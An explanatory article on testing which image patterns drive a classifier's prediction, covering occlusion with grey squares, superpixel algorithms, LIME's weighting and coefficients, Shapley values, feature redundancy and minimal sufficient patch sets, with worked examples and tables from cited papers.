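# Testing which patterns in an image drive a model's prediction, by hiding regions and editing textures and frequencies

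## Input patterns and experiments that change them

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse", "ship" and "goldfish". It computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks. A training procedure sets their internal numbers, often many millions of them, using labelled pictures, and nobody writes down a rule for what a horse looks like. Even when such a network is accurate, its users may not know whether it predicted "horse" for a particular picture because of the animal's outline, the texture of its coat or the field behind it.

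A manipulation experiment tests whether a pattern affects a model's prediction by changing that pattern in the input and comparing the outputs. For example, a researcher can hide the field in a photo of a horse, or smooth the horse's coat, and measure how much the classifier's score for "horse" changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance. They count 26 published methods that explain models by removing parts of the input.

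### The classifier and the pixel map

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns a score for each class, usually a probability. The score for class $y$ is written $f_y(x)$. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $x$ contains 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every position. A manipulation experiment only requires feeding in images and reading the scores, so the experimenter can treat the network as a black box.

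The more familiar kind of explanation is a pixel map, which scores each pixel's importance to one prediction and is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the image. A gradient map scores each pixel by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel's value, which is how fast the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages this derivative over a series of images that fade in from an empty baseline, often a black image, to the real image, then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. The scores of all pixels therefore add up to the difference between the class scores for the real image and the baseline.

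A gradient is exact, but it answers a narrow question: why did the network make this prediction rather than the one it would make for an infinitesimally different image? In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) find this question oddly artificial. Removing the field behind a horse is a large change, and the gradient at the original image may not predict its effect.

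Experiments can also produce pixel maps. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover an image with many random masks and record the class score for each masked version. Each pixel's importance is the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible. In one of their examples, a standard network, ResNet50, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map placed the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few black sheep. That is a reasonable guess, but the map only partly supports it, because the fleece's colour, its texture and the animal's outline all lie on the same pixels, and a score per pixel cannot separate them.

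### Encode, change, decode

To test colour against outline, the experimenter must change one and leave the other unchanged, so the experiment needs a more general unit than a pixel. A pattern (or feature) is any property of an input that a program can compute and alter. Mucsányi and colleagues use "feature" about as broadly, for any aggregation or description of the input, including single pixels, patches, whole objects and attributes such as "furry".

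The general recipe comes from de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*. It has five steps:

1. Encode the image $x$ as a list of patterns, $z(x) = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$.
2. Change some entries of the list and keep the rest.
3. Decode the altered list into an image, $\tilde{x}(z)$.
4. Run the classifier on that image.
5. Compare the output with the output for the unaltered list.

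The last step uses the unaltered list rather than the original photograph because some decoders are inexact. With these decoders, encoding and decoding a picture changes it slightly even if the list stays the same. If the comparison used the original photograph, the decoder's errors would be counted as effects of the pattern. De Mijolla and colleagues therefore explain the function $f_y(\tilde{x}(z))$, which applies the classifier to the decoder's output.

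One choice of $z$ is a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per superpixel. A superpixel is a connected group of pixels of similar colour that the experimenter treats as one unit. The decoder copies the original pixels where a superpixel's digit is one and fills the superpixel with a replacement, such as plain grey, where it is zero.

$z$ can also list a picture's Fourier components, the waves that add up to the picture, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples. The inverse Fourier transform restores the picture exactly, so the decoder adds no error. Unlike hiding a superpixel, weakening one wave changes pixels across the whole picture by a small amount and removes no region.

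Named attributes, such as hair colour or the presence of glasses, are harder to edit. No formula turns a photograph of a dark-haired person into the same photograph with blond hair, so the experimenter needs a second neural network that has learned to make the edit. Some of these networks produce the new image directly from the old one without writing out a list $z$, which is fine because the scheme only requires the edited image. A more serious problem is that a learned encoding may not keep its patterns separate. When de Mijolla and colleagues applied one to handwritten digits, the entry for stroke thickness also changed the size of the holes in the digits, so an experiment that changes that entry tests two patterns at once.

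The choice of $z$ determines which patterns the experiment can test. The scheme of Covert and colleagues also requires choosing which output to measure and how to combine many comparisons into one number per pattern. The output may be the probability of a class, its log-odds, or the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. These outputs can lead to different conclusions about the same region. For example, hiding the black sheep in the photograph above should lower the score for "cow", so the region had a large effect on that output. But hiding it also improves the prediction as a whole, which means the region was increasing the loss.

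### Deletion and insertion

Write $u(S)$ for the output when only the patterns in the set $S$ are present, and $D$ for the set of all of them. A single pattern $i$ then allows two simple experiments. Deletion starts from the full picture and takes the pattern away:

$$u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Insertion starts from an empty canvas and adds the pattern alone:

$$u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$$

Deleting a pattern from an image tests whether it is necessary for the prediction when everything else remains, and inserting it without the rest of the image tests whether it is sufficient. One wheel may be sufficient for the prediction "bicycle" without being necessary, because the second wheel is still there when the first is deleted.

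Petsiuk and colleagues used the same two words in a related sense, for tests that grade pixel maps. Their deletion test removes pixels from the highest importance score to the lowest and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the pixels that matter have high scores, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. Their insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

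Deletion and insertion can both introduce evidence of their own. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval region appears on a plain canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges to mislead the network. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) makes a more general case for preferring deletion. The first steps of a deletion test stay close to a real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas unlike anything in the data. The early part of a deletion curve is therefore more trustworthy than the early part of an insertion curve, but insertion is still useful because deletion cannot show whether a pattern is enough to produce the prediction.

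Either experiment can be run on one image or a whole dataset. A result from one image explains the model's prediction for that image and may not hold for others. Averaging over many images describes the model's general behaviour but hides variation. For example, a pattern that raises the score by 0.3 in half the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half has an average effect of zero. Averaging the change in loss instead of the change in score measures how much worse the model performs without the pattern.

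### Shapley values

Deletion and insertion are the two ends of a long range of experiments. Between them lie all the cases in which some of the other patterns are present and some are absent, and the effect of adding pattern $i$ may differ in each. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the earnings of a team among its members, averages over them all. Imagine adding the patterns one at a time in random order and noting how much the output changes when $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over every possible order:

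$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ patterns, $v(S)$ is the value when only the patterns in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three patterns, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases with one predecessor, and 1/3 when $i$ comes last. The first and last terms of the sum therefore correspond to single insertion and single deletion.

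The formula leaves open what $v(S)$ means for a classifier, which cannot run on half an input. The usual answer, and the one de Mijolla and colleagues start from, fills the absent entries from other images:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f_y(x_S \sqcup x'_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

The present entries come from the image $x$ under study and the absent ones from another image $x'$, drawn at random from the data. The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for splicing the two together, and $\mathbb{E}$ for averaging the classifier's output over many draws of $x'$. To work with patterns rather than pixels, they do the splicing in the encoded list and decode afterwards:

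$$\tilde{v}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[f_y\bigl(\tilde{x}(z_S(x) \sqcup z_{\bar{S}}(x'))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

For example, if hair colour is the absent pattern, this is the average score over versions of the same face with hair colours taken from other people in the dataset.

With random donors, a pattern that the classifier ignores has a Shapley value of exactly zero, provided the decoder changes nothing else along with it, because swapping the pattern never changes the output. This isn't true of the main alternative, which defines $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, the average output over images that agree with $x$ on the patterns in $S$. Suppose a classifier responds only to the outline of a cow, and cows in the data mostly stand on grass. Cows are common among images that share the grass, so the average score for "cow" is high and the grass gets credit, although the classifier never used it.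 Random donors are therefore better for measuring *reliance*, the degree to which a trained model's output depends on a pattern. However, they can produce off-distribution images, which are unlike those the model was trained on, such as a cow on the open sea. The output may then reflect the strangeness of the edit. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses the conditional definition and then assumes, as common practical methods do, that the features are independent of one another. The two definitions agree under that assumption, but it rarely holds in photographs.

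Shapley values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the gap between the output with every pattern and the output with none, and interchangeable patterns receive equal shares. Averaged over a labelled dataset, with $y$ as the true class of each image, they divide up the model's accuracy above what it would get from the class frequencies alone. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value to other summaries because of properties like these. Mucsányi and colleagues see no strong argument that any of the axioms is necessary, and they note that integrated gradients is also the only method to satisfy its own set of axioms. Their doubt seems right, because the axioms determine how to divide credit among patterns, and someone who only wants to know whether the model needs a pattern doesn't have to divide credit.

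The exact calculation uses all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ patterns, which is infeasible when each pixel is a pattern. De Mijolla and colleagues therefore estimated each value from 10,000 random draws and kept $n$ small. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, they grouped the Fourier components into 25 bands and treated each band as one pattern.

### When two patterns do the same work

Suppose a bicycle detector outputs 1 if at least one wheel is present and 0 if both are missing. In a picture that shows two wheels, deleting either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there. Deleting both changes the output to 0. Someone who ran only the single deletions would conclude that neither wheel matters, even though the output depends only on the wheels.

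The Shapley value does better. There are two orders. If A arrives first, the output rises from 0 to 1; if A arrives second, it is already 1 and nothing happens. So

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and B gets the same. The table sets this model beside another, which outputs 1 only if both regions are present.

| | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
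|---|---|---|
| Output with A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one of them | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of deleting A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of inserting A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values in the last row show that A matters in both models, but they don't distinguish the models, which respond in opposite ways to the loss of a region. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) analyzes the case in the left-hand column, with two identical models instead of two regions, and concludes that a Shapley value does not reveal redundancy. The Shapley values of one half also depend on what replaces the hidden regions. Suppose the replacements come from other photographs, of which a tenth contain a wheel at A and, independently, a tenth contain one at B. In the left-hand column, $v(\varnothing)$ is then $1 - 0.9 \times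 0.9 = 0.19$, and each Shapley value falls to about 0.41.

This kind of redundancy is well known outside toy examples. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that when two parts of a language model play an identical role and the prediction needs only one of them, leaving out one at a time assigns zero to both. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) deliberately creates this situation in images, using an optimiser to generate two features. Either feature alone brings the network's output to a chosen level, and removing one while the other is present changes nothing. According to the paper, a good explanation should credit the two equally. Covert and colleagues warn more generally that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter a great deal together.

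A zero from a single deletion is therefore weak evidence that a model does not rely on a pattern. A positive Shapley value also needs careful interpretation. In *MinShap* (2026), the value of a set of quantities is how well they predict an outcome. A quantity that adds nothing once all the others are known can still get a positive share, because it improves the prediction in orderings where it is added early. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs from four up, there are functions and inputs for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. "Irrelevant" here means that the feature belongs to no minimal set of features that suffices to fix the prediction on that input. This can happen because the Shapley formula averages over many altered inputs, and a feature can matter to the predictions on those without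 mattering to the prediction on the original input.

Deleting patterns in groups directly addresses redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly. A picture with 50 superpixels needs 50 single deletions and 1,225 deletions of pairs, and deleting pairs still won't reveal the effect of a texture that repeats over ten superpixels if any one of them is enough for the prediction. A dataset helps if some of its images lack one of the redundant patterns. In a photograph that shows only wheel A, for example, deleting A takes the output to 0. The check that takes the least computation is to run single insertions alongside the single deletions, which requires 102 runs of the classifier for 50 superpixels, including the full picture and the empty canvas. If a pattern has no effect when deleted but a large effect when inserted, it probably has a substitute elsewhere in the picture.

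## Hiding superpixels to find which regions matter

To find out which regions of a picture a prediction depends on, an experimenter first has to divide the picture into regions. If each region is a single pixel, overwriting it barely changes the photograph, because the pixels around it still show the same edge or patch of fur. Wei, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, compared their method with an earlier pixel-by-pixel one, which took about 30 minutes per image on a graphics processor and gave noisy maps, which they attribute to the tiny effect of each pixel.

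Hiding freely chosen groups of pixels creates the opposite problem. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues note in *SWAG* that changing a small selection of pixels can be enough to make a network fail. Such a change hides nothing a person would recognise, so it doesn't show which part of the scene the prediction depends on. Larger regions with fixed borders reduce both problems, because hiding a whole region removes enough to change the score and the experimenter cannot tune individual pixels.

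### The sliding grey square

The simplest region to hide is a square. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, recorded the network's probability for the correct class, then moved the square and repeated. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, which produces a heat map with one value per position.

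One of their pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The part of a picture that most strongly activates a network's internal units may therefore differ from the part that most affects its output.

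The map also depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) repeats the scan with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 by eye, as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. A small square may leave enough of a face visible for the network to recognise it, while a large one may cover the face and the ball together. Squares of any size also cut across outlines. If a square covers half an ear and some of the sky behind it, we cannot tell which caused the score to fall.

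### How SLIC draws superpixels

Superpixels follow the edges in the picture instead. A common way to make them is Simple Linear Iterative Clustering (SLIC), which Achanta and colleagues published in 2012. It describes each pixel by five numbers: three for its colour, in a colour space called CIELAB, and two for its position. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, set out the algorithm as follows:

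1. Choose the number of superpixels, $K$. For a picture with $N$ pixels, place $K$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/K}$.
2. Move each centre to the point in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that it doesn't start on an edge.
3. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre by the distance $D$ below, considering only centres whose $2S$-by-$2S$ search window contains the pixel.
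4. Replace each centre by the average colour and position of its pixels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres almost stop moving, then attach any stray fragments to a nearby superpixel.

The distance combines the difference in colour, $d_c$, with the distance in the picture, $d_s$:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

The compactness setting $m$ controls how much position counts relative to colour. A large $m$ keeps the superpixels close to the original grid squares, while a small $m$ lets them take irregular shapes that follow edges closely. According to Hartley and colleagues, the original version used $m = 10$.

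A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 196 superpixels has $S = 16$. Suppose one pixel is 8 pixels from centre A with a colour difference of 12, and 12 pixels from centre B with a colour difference of 5. With $m = 10$, its combined distance is 13 to A and about 9 to B, so it joins B, the centre with the more similar colour. With $m = 40$, the combined distances are about 23 and 30, so it joins A.

### How LIME scores the superpixels

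The best-known method that hides superpixels is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for text, tables and images. For an image, LIME hides many random subsets of the superpixels and fits a simple formula to the model's resulting scores. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how the standard software does this.

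The software first divides the picture into $d$ superpixels, by default with an algorithm called quickshift. Quickshift groups pixels by the same five numbers as SLIC but, according to Schallner and colleagues, gives no control over the number or size of the superpixels. The photographs in Garreau and Mardaoui's tests had about 60 superpixels on average.

The software then makes 1,000 altered copies of the picture, flipping a fair coin for each superpixel in each copy. Heads leaves the superpixel visible ($z_j = 1$), and tails overwrites it with its own mean colour ($z_j = 0$); Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. The classifier scores every copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, with a weight that depends only on the fraction $t$ of hidden superpixels:

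$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ (0.25 by default) controls how quickly the weight falls. The unaltered image has weight 1, a copy with half its superpixels hidden has weight 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden has weight 0.14.

Finally, the software fits a linear model by weighted least squares. It chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

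$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the classifier's score for copy $i$. The last term discourages large coefficients and has little effect with 1,000 copies and 60 superpixels. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the score rises when superpixel $j$ is visible. The software usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected a limited number of superpixels, ten in their image example, and fitted coefficients only for those.

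The following example uses invented scores. A photograph of a dog has three superpixels, covering its head, its body and the grass. Each can be either hidden or visible, so there are only eight possible copies.

| Visible superpixels | Score for "dog" (invented) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Head, body | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Head, grass | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Body, grass | 0.40 | 0.76 |
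| Head | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Body | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Grass | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

If each copy appears once and $\lambda$ is zero, the fitted formula is

$$\text{score} \approx 0.113 + 0.537\,z_{\text{head}} + 0.237\,z_{\text{body}} + 0.028\,z_{\text{grass}}$$

It gives 0.915 for the full picture, close to the actual 0.90. The coefficients are a little larger than the effects of deleting each region alone from the full picture (0.50, 0.20 and 0.02). This is because the head matters more to this classifier when the body is hidden (0.66 − 0.02 = 0.64) than when the whole dog is visible (0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50), and LIME averages over both situations. Weighting all copies equally would raise the coefficients to 0.575, 0.275 and 0.035.

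Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier. They trained one on 20 pictures to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations helped, although nearly half the students had already suspected the snow before seeing them.

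The method can reveal a pattern only if hiding a region removes that pattern. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, no set of superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and Mardaoui analyse LIME mathematically and find that, as the number of copies grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the picture, its superpixels and the settings. When the bandwidth is large, so that all copies count about equally, these values have a simple form:

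$$\beta_j \approx \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 0]$$

This is the average score of the copies that show superpixel $j$ minus the average score of those that hide it. For the bicycle detector from the previous section, the formula gives each wheel 1/2, the same as its Shapley value, whether the detector needs one wheel or both.

LIME is also less local than its name suggests. With 60 superpixels, about 99% of the copies hide between 20 and 40 of them. The formula gives these copies weights from 0.76 (20 hidden) down to 0.24 (40 hidden), so the fit favours copies with fewer hidden superpixels, but hardly any copy is close to the original picture. A LIME coefficient therefore mostly describes what a region adds to a picture with about half of its content missing.

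It is also unclear how many copies LIME needs before its coefficients settle. In Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem, the number that guarantees a given precision grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the bandwidth. For 60 superpixels and the default bandwidth, this factor is about $10^{40}$. That is a worst-case guarantee, and for simple models of handwritten digits, the coefficients the software computed from 1,000 copies matched the predicted values. Results are less stable with real networks and photographs. Wei and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same picture gave visibly different explanations, and *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) shows LIME maps that vary between random seeds. LIME users should therefore run it several times and ignore differences between regions that are no larger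 than the differences between runs.

Garreau and Mardaoui's most useful result concerns a simple shape detector, a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the picture contains the shape and hidden superpixels turn black. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, as they should. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, the detector needs all of them. A copy that shows superpixel $j$ also shows the other $p-1$ with probability $1/2^{p-1}$, and a copy that hides $j$ always scores 0, so

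$$\beta_j \approx \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

for every superpixel that contains part of the shape. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the coefficient halves even if only a very small part of the shape crosses into a second superpixel, and that sliver's superpixel gets as much credit as the one with the rest of the shape.

They describe the importance as evenly divided, but when a shape spans three or more superpixels, the shares add up to less than 1. Three superpixels get 1/4 each, for a total of 3/4, and five get 1/16 each, for a total of 5/16. Shapley values would still add up to 1. LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so the effect on rankings is easy to calculate. If a score is the average of two shape detectors, one for a shape inside a single superpixel and one for a shape cut into five, both shapes matter equally to the score. Yet the superpixel with the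 intact shape gets 0.5, while each of the other five gets about 0.03.

For a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, the result is exact:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

Here $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$, $\xi_u$ is the original value of pixel $u$, and $\bar{\xi}_u$ is its replacement. If the replacement is nearly the same as the original, the coefficient is close to zero however large $\lambda_u$ is. This can easily happen with mean-colour filling, because superpixel algorithms are designed to find areas of uniform colour.

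The linear formula suggests a shortcut for smooth networks: adding up integrated gradients over each superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-ranked superpixels from the two methods, dividing the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small pictures, but between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks on photographs, where random choice would give about 0.05. The shortcut needs 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 runs of the classifier, but for modern networks it often picks different regions.

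### Hiding one superpixel at a time

Wei and colleagues stay closer to the original picture by hiding one superpixel at a time, which they call superpixel-based prediction difference analysis. They divide a picture into 200 SLIC superpixels and repaint each one ten times, each time in a flat colour drawn at random from the picture's own colours, so that common colours come up more often. The average score over the ten versions estimates the prediction without that superpixel, $p(c \mid X_{\setminus i})$, and the superpixel's importance is the difference between this average and the original score. A whole picture takes 2,000 runs, or about three minutes on their hardware, which is roughly as long as LIME takes.

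For most of their maps they measure the difference in log-odds:

$$\omega_i = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid X)}{1 - p(c \mid X)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid X_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(c \mid X_{\setminus i})}$$

This makes changes near certainty count for more. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 gives $\omega = 3.46$, but an equal fall from 0.55 to 0.46 gives 0.52. Modern classifiers often predict with a probability close to 1, so plain differences in probability would make many regions look unimportant.

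A region's score can be negative. In a picture that a network classified as a macaw with probability 0.997, the bird's long tail supported the prediction, while repainting parts of its body increased the network's macaw score. Wei and colleagues explain that the body is less useful for telling macaws from other birds. That is plausible but untested, and the paint itself may have raised the score.

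Both this method and LIME hide superpixels, but they can disagree without either being wrong. If another visible region can substitute for a region, deleting that region alone gives it a score of zero. LIME would usually give it a positive score, because many of LIME's altered copies of the image hide the substitute. Wei and colleagues prefer their own maps because they look more consistent and agree better with human intuition, but neither reason is evidence about the network.

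### When the borders are in the wrong place

All of these methods work best if superpixel borders match the units that the classifier uses. There is little reason to expect a match, because SLIC and quickshift calculate borders from the picture alone and so draw the same ones for every classifier. For example, a network that recognises dogs by the arrangement of eyes and nose uses a pattern that crosses several areas of colour. Garreau and Mardaoui's result for split shapes suggests that LIME would give each of these areas too little credit.

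Schallner and colleagues measured how much the choice of superpixel algorithm affects LIME's results. They trained a ResNet50 network to recognise malaria in pictures of blood cells and collected 85 pictures that it correctly classified as infected, each with one visible sign of infection. They ran LIME with several superpixel algorithms and scored how well the top-ranked superpixel matched an area that a person had marked as relevant, with 1 meaning that the two areas coincide.

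| Superpixel algorithm | Mean overlap with the marked area | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The network and the pictures were the same in every row of the table, so the differences come from the segmentation. Changing quickshift's settings alone raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.89. The table doesn't show which explanation is most faithful to the network, because Schallner and colleagues measured agreement with a person and tuned the methods to maximise it. If the network had relied on something other than the parasite, a faithful explanation would have scored badly. The researchers expect the ranking to change for other kinds of pictures, because compact watershed makes small, even superpixels that suit parasites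 but would cut up large, irregular features.

The number of superpixels involves a similar compromise. Wei and colleagues tried 100, 200, 300 and 400 on the macaw. More, smaller superpixels showed more detail but also more noise, so they chose 200.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic superpixels fail on noisy pictures and partly covered objects. It instead lets the user outline an area, such as a skin lesion, before an algorithm divides up the rest. This works well for testing a specific hypothesis, such as whether the classifier depends on the lesion, but less well for discovering a cue the user hasn't thought of.

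XRAI, a method by Kapishnikov and colleagues, makes several overlapping sets of superpixels instead of one. According to Hartley and colleagues, it also expands each superpixel by 5 pixels to include the edge around an area, then scores the areas with integrated gradients. The expansion makes sense because an object's outline lies where two superpixels meet, and a tight border would split the outline between them.

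In SWAG, Hartley and colleagues use the classifier itself to place the borders. They calculate how strongly each pixel influences the class score with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. They then add the difference in this value, $d_g$, to the SLIC distance, with separate scales for colour, position and gradient:

$$D' = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}$$

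Borders now tend to form between areas of high and low influence as well as between colours. A superpixel's score is the average influence of its pixels, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute. In deletion tests on four datasets with two networks each, SWAG did better than the other region-based methods in every combination except ResNet50 on dog breeds, where LIME did well. Hartley and colleagues suggest that LIME's larger superpixels matched whole dog heads, while SWAG concentrated on eyes and mouths.

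SWAG is useful for proposing regions, but it scores them using gradients instead of hiding them, so it has the same weaknesses as other gradient methods. If the gradient map is misleading, both the borders and the scores will be wrong. An experimenter could avoid part of this problem by taking the borders from SWAG and measuring the effect of hiding each region.

More recent work takes segments from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which replaces quickshift with Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects in many kinds of pictures. It also arranges the segments in a hierarchy, so an object can contain its parts. The rest of LIME stays the same, including the random hiding and the linear fit. These segments are easier to name than patches of similar colour, which also helps with questions about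 concepts. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, finds the superpixels most associated with a concept such as "grassland" and those most involved in a decision such as "cow", and measures how much they overlap.

Object-shaped segments still assume that the classifier divides a scene as people do, and it may not. They also differ greatly in size, and hiding a segment that covers half the picture will usually lower the score more than hiding a small one, even if the classifier uses nothing specific in it. With a hierarchy of segments, the experimenter can hide a whole dog, then its head, then its eyes, and see at which level the effect appears. With a flat segmentation, the experimenter can repeat the test using a different algorithm or number of superpixels. A region that matters under only one set of borders is probably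 an artefact of those borders.

### The smallest sets of regions that suffice

A list with one number per region cannot show which regions work together and which can replace each other. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, therefore searched for minimal sufficient sets. Such a set $N$ of regions keeps at least 90% of the original class probability when everything else is blurred, while no smaller set inside it does:

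$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\,f_c(I), \qquad \max_{n \subset N} f_c(n) < 0.9\,f_c(I)$$

If a detector can recognize a bicycle from either wheel alone, each wheel is a minimal sufficient set. If it needs both wheels, the only minimal sufficient set is the pair.

Jiang and colleagues divided every picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches so that they did not have to choose a segmentation algorithm. The patch borders are arbitrary but the same for every network, which makes the comparison fair. The researchers looked for minimal sufficient sets in 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, using a beam search that extends only the five most promising combinations at each step. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted how many of the reduced sets kept at least half of the original probability.

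They did this for two main families of network: convolutional networks, which apply small filters to local neighbourhoods, and transformers, which let every part of a picture influence the processing of every other part. The table gives averages per picture for six of the thirteen networks.

| Network | Type | Minimal sufficient sets | Patches per set | Reduced sets that keep half the probability |
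|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Newer convolutional | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

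The newer convolutional networks can predict confidently from many different sets of about six patches, but they lose confidence quickly when a patch is missing from a set. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour disjunctive, because it resembles a logical "or" between small groups of patches. Ordinary transformers need more patches, but removing some of them lowers the probability only gradually, which the paper calls compositional behaviour.

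Set size explains some of the gap in the last column, since a set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets and a set of six has only 62. It cannot explain all of it, because ConvNeXt-T has nine times as many reduced sets that keep half the probability as ResNet50-C2, though the two networks' sets are about the same size. The networks also behave alike on many individual images, and Jiang and colleagues stress that the differences appear only as averages over a large dataset.

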